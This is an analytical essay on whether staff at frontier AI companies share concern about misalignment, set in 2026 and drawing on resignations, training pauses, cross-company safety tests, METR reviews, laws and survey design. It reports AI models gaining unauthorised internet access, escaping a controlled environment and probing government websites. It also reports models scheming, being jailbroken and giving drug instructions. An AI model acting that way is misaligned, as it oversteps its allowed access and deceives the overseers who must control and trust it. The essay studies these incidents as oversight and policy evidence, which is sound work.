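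Coxon told TIME that he had talked to "many" colleagues about resigning, and that they broadly agreed the industry's course carried significant risks. These conversations are evidence, but the colleagues he talked to were not a random sample. People tend to discuss a frightening subject with those who already take it seriously. Suppose 30% of a company's staff are worried about misalignment, and that they are three times as likely as other staff to discuss it with Coxon. Then 56% of the people he talks to will be worried, and he will get the impression that most of the staff are. Psychologists have also found that people overestimate how many others share their opinions (the false consensus effect).

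"Significant risks" is also a weaker phrase than "kill us all". A colleague who feared a wave of cyberattacks could have agreed with Coxon in conversation that the risks were significant, and still have been startled by his third post.

Coxon's account is better evidence of what staff say than of what they think. He told the Wall Street Journal that terms such as "crunch time" and "endgame" had become common inside the labs, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*. Other employees could easily confirm or deny this. The terms would suggest that staff expect something momentous soon, but a team about to release an exciting product might talk similarly.

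Coxon also gave a reason why worried staff may be hard to find. He described an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which staff accept that the race is happening and try to make their own work as safe as possible. People who feel this way don't quit, and many may not post anything either. If he is right, outsiders can't tell from an employee's silence whether that person is worried or content.

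The same problem is worse for Marks, who made a claim about several companies while working at one. He could know a good deal about the others from friends, conferences and colleagues who used to work at them. But people who left OpenAI for Anthropic don't represent OpenAI's staff, and his contacts elsewhere probably include many alignment researchers. He is unlikely to have discussed extinction with, for example, a Google engineer who never thinks about it.

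The speed of the response raises a separate doubt about whether it reflects agreement that already existed. According to paddo, Zvi Mowshowitz called it a preference cascade, in which people reveal a belief they already held once they see others do so. Lichtenberg suggests it was instead what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. This second process creates agreement or makes it look larger than it is.

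Mowshowitz's explanation fits the main speakers better. Hubinger, Marks, Coxon and Pachocki had all signed the July letter, and Pachocki had written about the dangers before Coxon resigned. It is much harder to tell for people who first spoke up after the thread had reached a hundred million readers. Any earlier posts they made would be the best evidence.

### What sceptics say about the danger itself

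Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, considers AI-enabled cyberattacks and disinformation serious risks. But he told Business Insider that he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI would kill all humans. People live in many remote places, and killing all of them is far harder than causing a disaster.

In reply, Goedecke lists some ways AI could kill everyone, including armed robots, self-replicating machines and changes that make the planet unliveable. He also argues that the exact death toll hardly matters, because anyone who thought AI might kill 99% of people would want the same policies as someone who thought it might kill everyone. He is right about policy, but his scenarios depend on technologies that don't yet exist at the necessary scale. Marcus could accept that they are conceivable and still find a 10% chance within ten years absurd.

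Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's chief technology officer, said it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop". He called Coxon's message an accumulation of everyone's fears in one well-written tweet, and argued that the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could reduce the potential harms. Michael is right that a thread can be moving without containing new evidence, and Coxon acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets. Michael's remedy is less convincing, because Coxon and Marks both blame competition between companies for the danger. Michael was also speaking for a department in a legal dispute with Anthropic.

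Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are frightened of superintelligent AI that their companies are not able to create.

Benthall objects that the claim is too vague to assess. He defines risk as R = H × E × V, where H is the probability of a hazard, E is the value of what is exposed to it and V is how vulnerable the exposed thing is. For extinction, E is enormous, but "AI" describes the hazard far too loosely to give H a value. He also wonders what Marks means by outcomes "similarly bad" to extinction. Marks may mean a permanent loss of control over the future, but Benthall is still right that two employees could endorse the sentence with quite different disasters in mind.

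Staff could share the belief even if Marcus, Michael and Newport are right about the danger. Hamiel's argument in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026) depends on the belief being common. He finds the prediction of extinction preposterous and thinks Coxon picked it up from his surroundings, "huffing the fumes" of the labs. If employees mostly absorb their fears from one another, a thousand worried employees are much weaker evidence of danger than a thousand independent judgements, though they would still share the concern.

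Some people outside the companies have reached similar conclusions, so working at a lab can't fully explain the concern. More than three years after leaving Google, Hinton told BBC Newsnight that a 10% risk of human extinction was a "not unreasonable" estimate. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who has spent most of his career at a university, issued a similar warning in May 2026.

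## What the companies do together and at their own cost

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI twice paused training of its most capable models and said it lost ground to competitors as a result. Anthropic, whose staff sound more alarmed, did not pause. Both companies later released stronger models while asking for limits that would apply to everyone. Their leaders' fear of misalignment could explain this behavior, but so could fear of lawsuits, regulators or losing their best researchers.

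A costly act can be much stronger evidence of concern than a statement, as an invented example shows. Suppose outsiders think there is a 50% chance that a company's leaders are seriously worried about misalignment. Worried leaders would publish a statement of concern 90% of the time, and unworried leaders would do so 60% of the time because it looks good. A statement then raises the chance that the leaders are worried only to 60%. Halting an important training run would lose the company money and perhaps market position, so suppose worried leaders would do it 40% of the time and unworried leaders only 10%. A halt then raises the chance from 50% to 80%. If there is no halt, the chance falls only to 40%, because even worried leaders would usually carry on.

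Executives decide whether to halt a run, so a pause is evidence about their beliefs first and about their employees' beliefs only indirectly.

### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published the results in late August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models. Each company relaxed some safeguards around its models so the tests could run.

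OpenAI tested the Claude models in four areas. The models did well at following a developer's standing instructions when a user tried to override them, for example by tricking the model into revealing a secret password. They were generally easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On factual questions designed to provoke invented answers, they declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's two models answered more often and made up more answers. The fourth area was scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its overseers would reject. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least, and Opus 4 schemed more when it could reason before answering.

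According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy (excessive agreement with users), whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with human misuse, and abilities that could undermine safety tests and oversight. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model seemed seriously misaligned and that o3 behaved best. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more often with simulated misuse, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

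Evaluators at both companies tested whether models deceive their overseers or protect themselves from them, which is the overlap most relevant to shared concern. OpenAI wrote that it already tracked deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. The companies' other interests differed. OpenAI spent much of its effort on jailbreaks and made-up facts, which are mainly problems of misuse and reliability. Some of Anthropic's tests covered areas that OpenAI called specialised, including categories named "Spirituality & Gratitude" and "Bizarre Behavior". Teams that agree on what a misaligned model would do may still disagree about whether such a model is likely to kill anyone.

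The scores don't show which company's models were safer. In one test, for instance, OpenAI gave Claude prompts that people had found by attacking OpenAI's own models, and Claude may have different weak points. The exercise also did both companies little harm. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when the results appeared, so most of the embarrassing ones were about models it was replacing.

Researchers have also cooperated without using their employers' models. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper on keeping models' written reasoning readable, has staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among its authors.

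### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI interrupted its work several times in 2026, and press accounts don't always separate the interruptions. The table lists them in rough order.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| July, immediately after the attack on Hugging Face | Use of frontier models in research clusters where they could run code or use tools with internet access | Securing the research environment |
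| Two weeks, announced on 18 August without start or end dates | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Strengthening and attacking its own test environments, and extending monitoring |
| From 7 August | Work on Astra, then unreleased, that did not meet stricter security rules | OpenAI could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyberattack ability |
| Still on hold on 18 August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Gathering more evidence of alignment first |
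| 20 September to 1 October | The training run in which a model had got online, and later all other training, evaluation and tool use by the most capable models | Fixing a gap in network restrictions and testing the fix |

The July and August entries come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, describes the pause announced in August as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the first halt to July. According to Axios, Sam Altman said in late July that the Hugging Face attack had already forced the company to pause training, so Forlini and Condon may mean the same pause.

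The September pause was the broadest. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". When that assumption failed, OpenAI stopped the run and later paused other work on its most capable models. Condon dates the wider pause to about 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. The wider pause therefore lasted about six days, while the original run was idle for eleven.

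All of this fell short of a halt to AI development. In August OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on its products. Two weeks and eleven days together make up about 7% of a year, and for most of that time only some of the company's training stopped. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. This is consistent with the pause, because the number of small experiments can rise while a few very large runs wait, but it shows that OpenAI's research as a whole had not stopped.

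Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the pauses cost. The company described "great cost and delays to frontier research" in August, and Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, later wrote of a "real competitive cost". Experts told Forlini that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost $4–15 million. At Anthropic's rate of spending on computing that autumn, $15 million would last less than four hours. The delay to new models and the monitoring that OpenAI added presumably each cost far more. The Next Web reports that OpenAI will not charge customers for the monitoring.

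### What the pauses show about concern

Most of these interruptions followed an incident, which makes the motive hard to judge. The restrictions on Astra are better evidence of motive, because OpenAI imposed them after test results rather than an attack, and says Astra had no part in the Hugging Face breach. But the danger was the model's skill at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended systems, which would be alarming in a criminal's hands even if the model were perfectly obedient.

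OpenAI had also constrained itself in advance through its Preparedness Framework, which Forlini describes as a commitment to pause at the Critical level. The April 2025 text is slightly weaker, because the safeguards it promises at that level might not require a pause. Ignoring the framework the first time it applied would still have been embarrassing, particularly before a stock market flotation. The restrictions show that an old promise still had some influence on the company in August 2026, but they are less clear evidence of how worried its leadership was that month.

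The delay to the largest reinforcement learning run is the closest OpenAI came to making a sacrifice over misalignment itself. The company said it wanted "more evidence of alignment before proceeding", and it moved safety and alignment work into the newly secured environments ahead of other work. Stronger sandboxes (isolated test environments) might have been enough if it had been worried only about liability for break-ins. Altman told the newsletter writer Alex Heath that unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

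Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, suggested to Axios that OpenAI had another motive for the pause, which was to keep even more of its researchers from leaving. If he is right, the pause is good evidence that staff were worried, even if Altman was not, because executives would have given up training time to keep worried employees. It would also mean that those employees were numerous or valuable enough to affect a decision worth many millions of dollars.

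### Anthropic's response to its own incidents

Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing. Axios reports that the company had given them internet access by mistake, so the models did not technically escape. According to eWeek, Meta disclosed similar incidents. The Next Web reports that a version of Claude Mythos got out of a controlled environment in April.

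Anthropic argued in a 186-page report published on 14 August that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that had led OpenAI to stop, so it did not need to pause its most capable models. Like OpenAI, it gave some models to selected partners before a wider release, which delays some revenue. It also redirected some of its interpretability research towards real misbehaviour. These steps cost the company something, but much less than stopping a frontier training run would.

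In June the White House used national security powers to force Anthropic to take two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide. The shutdown probably cost Anthropic more than any interruption it chose for itself, but it isn't evidence of concern at the company about misalignment, because the government made the decision.

Anthropic's staff appeared more concerned than OpenAI's, but only OpenAI paused. About 10% of Anthropic's staff signed the July letter, against 3% of OpenAI's, and Jacob Coxon thought Anthropic's employees understood the danger better. The simplest explanation for the pause is that OpenAI had the worse accident and started with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's leaders might also have been more worried about superintelligence in a few years' time and less worried about the models they had in August. Comparing the companies only by whether they paused would therefore mostly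 show which one had recently had a scare.

### Stronger models and weaker promises

Neither company stopped for long. Axios reported that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within weeks of announcing the August pause, and that Brockman called the model a "generational leap in capability". OpenAI's list of safety announcements for the months after the September pause includes an update to two smaller GPT-6 models on 7 October, GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and a specialised cybersecurity model on 5 November. Anthropic had moved on to Claude Mythos 5.2 by the end of the autumn.

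These releases are some evidence against the strongest version of the claim that staff share a concern about misalignment. Executives who thought each new model had a substantial chance of ending the world would release it only if they were very confident in their safeguards or very sure that someone else would build it. OpenAI described Astra as the world's most intelligent and most aligned model, so its leaders at least claimed such confidence about that model.

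In February 2026 Anthropic had also removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy a promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, whatever competitors did. Five months later, when the summer's incidents raised the question of a pause, the company had more freedom to decide.

OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to remain more protective than the rival. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman has since said no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do, though OpenAI's 2025 rule allowed this.

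Giving up a promise that could bring a large loss is evidence, just as keeping one is. It makes Anthropic's leaders seem less likely to accept such a loss alone. It is much weaker evidence that they aren't worried, because they may have concluded that stopping alone would achieve nothing.

### Proposals for joint limits

If no company wants to stop alone, a company worried about misalignment should want them all to stop together. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios. On 9 September, Lehane (2026) set out OpenAI's support for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

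On 22 November, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed something more specific. Developers would agree on limits they would not cross until they understood their models' behaviour better and had stronger tools for monitoring it. They would also check one another's safety claims, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done on a small scale in 2025. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman endorsed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that if building superintelligence meant people losing control of their future, they would prefer not to build it at all.

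In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) sets out the two principles in Altman and Brockman's essay. Limits on how far AI may exceed people can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer must show adequate safeguards before it passes each limit. They don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. So far, OpenAI has given up almost nothing for the proposal except some secrecy, because Pachocki published measurements that the company had kept private since at least 2019.

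Those measurements are of perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *pᵢ* to the word fragment that actually comes next, its loss over *N* fragments is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that gives every correct fragment a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as though it were always choosing between two equally likely options. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. (Stanciuc calls the 0.99 itself a perplexity, but perplexity is never below 1 and OpenAI's newest models score under 0.8, so the published figures must be losses.)

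Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He accepted the aim of pacing development, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to collaborate, but disputed the use of loss as the measure. OpenAI calculates its loss on private code that it keeps out of training, and Anthropic uses its own private code, so the two companies' figures may not be comparable. A limit on loss would also cover only pretraining. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index because OpenAI trained o1 further after pretraining. Kaplan warned that companies facing a cap on pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". He also raised the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic had partly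 done this that autumn by giving the evaluator METR access to internal data.

Kaplan's objection is the kind that someone worried about misalignment would make, since he points out how a limit could fail to prevent the danger. A competitor without that worry would also have reasons to reject a yardstick that OpenAI had chosen, but it would be less likely to publish its own scores or suggest letting outsiders in to check.

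Companies have made a less demanding joint promise in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed it on 9 November, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. These terms are so loose that whether a company signed is weak evidence of how concerned it is, especially for Google and Meta, which had both signed the Seoul commitments in 2024.

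### Why worried companies might still race

A simple game shows how two companies could both want to slow down and both refuse to. Suppose companies A and B share a market worth 100 points. If both slow down or both race, they get 50 each. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. The probability of catastrophe is 2% if both slow down, 6% if one races and 10% if both do. Each company counts a catastrophe as a loss of 500 points, so its payoff is its share of the market minus 500 times the probability of catastrophe.

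| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 40, B gets 40 | A gets −10, B gets 50 |
| **A races** | A gets 50, B gets −10 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B slows down, A does better by racing (50 instead of 40). If B races, A still does better by racing (0 instead of −10). B is in the same position, so both race and get nothing, although each would get 40 if both slowed down. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and in July Axios used the term for the AI companies' position.

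Now suppose that neither company cares about catastrophe, only about the market. Racing gets A 80 points instead of 50 if B slows down, and 50 instead of 20 if B races, so both companies race again. An outsider who sees two companies racing can't tell whether they are worried about catastrophe. But an enforceable agreement would gain the worried companies 40 points each and the others nothing.

Racing does imply a limit to how much a company cares about catastrophe, at least in this version of the game. If A slows down alone, it lowers the probability of catastrophe by four percentage points and gives up 30 points of market. If A counted a catastrophe as a loss of more than 750 points, slowing down would be worth it whatever B did. Human extinction is surely worse than losing seven or eight markets, so a critic could fairly ask why people who expect it don't stop.

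Samuel Marks's answer was that less responsible competitors would carry on. To represent this in the game, suppose the probability of catastrophe is 10% if at least one company races, because one uncontrolled system is enough to cause it. If B races, A would lose 30 points by slowing down and the risk would stay the same, so A races too, however terrible it thinks the catastrophe would be. But if A knew that B would slow down, it would now prefer to do the same, because it would get 40 points instead of 30.

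In the original game, each company would break an agreement even if it trusted the other to comply, so the agreement needs penalties. In the changed game, reliable proof that the other company had slowed down could be enough to get a company to comply. Altman and Brockman's essay provides for neither penalties nor an outside verifier. Kaplan's embedded evaluators could supply the proof but not the penalties.

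Some executives may also believe that the world is safer if their own company leads, because it would be more careful than its rivals. Racing would then be a way of acting on their concern. Anyone who owns shares in the company also has a financial reason to believe this.

Real companies can slow down by degrees, which the game leaves out. OpenAI could stop some runs for two weeks without losing close to 30 points of market share, and a short pause may protect revenue if it prevents another accident. Axios quotes Freedman as expecting the length of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment. No company has let a rival overtake it for a year, which would be much stronger evidence of concern.

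### The cost of agreeing in public

The game also assumes that slowing down together is no more profitable than racing. But a joint slowdown could save each company billions of dollars in computing, so even executives who don't fear AI might welcome it. Competition law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less hard. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI's successor, SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

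Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk about safety, whereas Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Altman had also told reporters in July that OpenAI helped shape the wording of the staff letter, a remark that a plaintiff's lawyer would want to quote. Competitors' public statements don't by themselves amount to an agreement, and the subscribers may well lose. But plaintiffs who win private American antitrust cases can recover three times their losses, and even a weak case is expensive to defend.

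After that date, calling for a joint slowdown carried a legal risk that it had not clearly carried in July. Pachocki, Altman, Brockman and Kaplan still did so in November and December, which makes their statements slightly better evidence of sincerity than they would have been in the summer. The suit also gives everyone else at the four companies a reason to keep quiet, so a Google researcher who says nothing about pacing may just be following a lawyer's advice.

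## Assessment by outsiders, and how agreement could be measured

In 2026 outsiders examined frontier developers more closely than before, mainly their models, policies and pace of research. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees for a study of how much AI speeds up the company's work. No outside assessor appears to have asked staff at several companies whether they regard misalignment as a catastrophic risk. A survey could ask this while hiding each person's answer, though hiding the answers would make the results less precise.

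### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR put the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff on the study, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff looked at how well Anthropic's models performed, including some it had not released, and at figures on headcount and the computing power used for training. They also saw surveys of employees, but did not try the unreleased models themselves. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR alone controlled the methods and conclusions, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

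Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of a composite benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

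METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on this, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. If people can't agree on what is speeding up their own workplace, it would be surprising if they all gave similar odds of a catastrophe that has never happened, though they could disagree about the cause of the acceleration and still agree about the danger.

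Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators could disclose that a redaction mattered, but not what had been removed. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, the company refused to supply the missing material. Pip White, its head of UK and Ireland, accepted in a letter of 4 December that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026).

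METR also compared two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and the press repeated this, for example in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

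Jacob Coxon had said that executives sound calmer in public than in private. METR read both texts, so its comparison is a rare check on his claim, and it supports him slightly. The public wording was more reassuring, but the difference was small and concerned the speed of research, not anyone's fear of extinction.

As part of the study, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. This could have tested the company's estimate that safety used 6% of its research computing, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

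### How independent the evaluators are

Evaluators that want continued access to companies have a reason to soften their criticism, and METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined its offer, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work.

The terms of these reviews have varied a good deal. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access". In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says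 that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess, and that it is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal AI agents. According to METR, its earlier partners in pilot risk assessments include Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Competing companies have therefore already let in the same outsider, as a survey covering all of them would require.

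### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades companies from the outside. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies using 37 indicators in six domains. It converts grades to numbers on the scale American universities use, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. An independent panel of experts assigned the grades in the previous edition, according to Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025).

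| Company | Overall | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | F | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | F | D |

Anthropic and OpenAI have the same grade for existential safety, the domain closest to misalignment. Anthropic's overall lead comes from other domains, including governance and information sharing, where a company can score well by publishing more. If the index measured how worried employees are, the equal grades would be hard to reconcile with Coxon's account or the signature rates on the July letter.

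The AI Safety Index doesn't measure whether staff share a concern about misalignment. In the 2025 editions, its existential safety indicators covered a company's strategy, internal monitoring and research, which the panel judged from documents and from what the company told it. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores don't certify how safely models perform in production either. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Executives make and withdraw such commitments, and the grade would be the same even if many employees objected to the change.

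The institute also sends companies a questionnaire. For the December 2025 edition, five leading companies answered it for the first time, which Cumming presents as a win for transparency. The questions have covered whistleblowing policies, outside testing and the internal use of models. In July 2025 the institute found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. A published policy is useful to an employee who wants to raise a concern, but it doesn't show how many employees are concerned. A company representative fills in the questionnaire, and could do so accurately without knowing what most colleagues think.

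### What the law gives staff and outsiders

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers who report some dangers. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to a guide by METR (2026), these large developers must publish a safety framework, report on risks when they release a model, and send the state quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

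California law protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, including a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, to a government agency. Only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are also protected when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear who counts as a covered employee. The term might include everyone who works on information security, or only part of a safety team. Contractors fall outside both groups, although companies often hire them to test models. Early drafts of the bill covered more people, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*.

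The danger must be "specific and substantial" and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model evading its developer's control counts as a possible cause. An engineer's discovery that a particular model has disabled its monitoring and could spread through a power company's network might well qualify. Evan Hubinger's forecast about extinction would probably be too general, because it concerns systems nobody has built yet.

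SB 53's protection also depends on who receives the warning. A covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, and FindLaw reproduces the clause that bans contracts preventing such reports. Posting on X is not one of these channels, so the law gave Coxon, Hubinger and Samuel Marks little protection when they warned the public. Coxon, who worked on pretraining, might not have been a covered employee anyway.

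Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers. The company has to send monthly updates to the person who made the report and inform its officers and directors at least quarterly, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections*. An employer that retaliates faces a state fine of up to $10,000, which is trivial for these companies, though the employee can also sue for damages.

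No whistleblower report under SB 53 has become public. That is only weak evidence that staff are content, because reports to the attorney general are confidential and internal reports stay inside the company. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of the reports received from covered employees. Even then, a rising count could reflect more danger, more worry or just greater awareness of how to report.

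Other laws go further in places. Illinois' SB 315 will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor will check whether the company followed its own framework and published what it should have, not whether its models are safe. The law also bars retaliation for disclosing violations. METR's guide suggests that this may protect employees who talk to the press, because the law doesn't specify who may receive the disclosure. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles California's law but sets faster deadlines for reporting incidents.

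The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest to measuring what staff think. Its signatories, who include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, commit to a healthy risk culture in which employees can challenge decisions. The Code lists several signs of such a culture, including an anonymous survey finding that staff feel comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks. No company appears to have published the results of such a survey. Since 2004, an American government agency has offered hospitals a standard staff questionnaire on safety culture, and it publishes comparisons across hundreds of them. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have done anything similar for frontier developers.

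### Polls that companies run on their own staff

Anthropic already polls its researchers, but about productivity rather than misalignment. One of its system cards reported that heavy users of its models put their own speed-up at a median of two times and a mean of more than three, according to a summary quoted in *wunan's shortform*. The gap implies that a few people gave very high figures. In an October 2026 Slack poll, taken by emoji reaction, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence and estimated that the company's progress was about two times faster.

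In METR's 2025 experiment with experienced programmers, the participants thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about people's estimates of their own speed. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The report only summarised the answers, although Anthropic shared some of the non-public evidence behind the report with METR, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

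Anthropic has used interviews in the same way. In a passage quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*, the company attributes a jump in capability to human research and says it interviewed the people involved to confirm this. It conceded that this was its most direct evidence and also the hardest to substantiate publicly.

Employees can report a fear of misalignment from their own knowledge, which they cannot do for a productivity gain. But polling them by emoji on Slack would not work, because colleagues can normally see who clicked on which emoji. These polls do show that a company can question its researchers quickly and with little effort. It can also sort the answers by rank, much as *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) tracked hiring by seniority. That study also followed the same employees over time as they adopted AI tools.

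### A survey of several companies

A good survey would start from each company's full staff list. Because alignment teams are small, an independent host, such as a university survey centre, would invite all their members and a random sample of other staff. The list would confirm that respondents are employees and show who did not reply, which no existing survey of AI researchers can do for a frontier developer. The company would add each person's role and seniority to the list beforehand, using the same categories as every other company. Otherwise, a "member of technical staff" might be a new graduate at one company and the head of a research group at another.

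The host would send each person a single-use link and store the answers separately from the names. The employer would know whom the host invited, but not who answered.

Researchers would need to ask every company's staff the same questions, specifying the event and the date. They could ask for the probability that, before 2037, AI systems acting against their developers' intentions kill more than a tenth of humanity or permanently take control from people. They could also ask employees to rank that danger against misuse, job losses and falling behind a competitor. The rankings would test Coxon's comparison of OpenAI's staff with Anthropic's.

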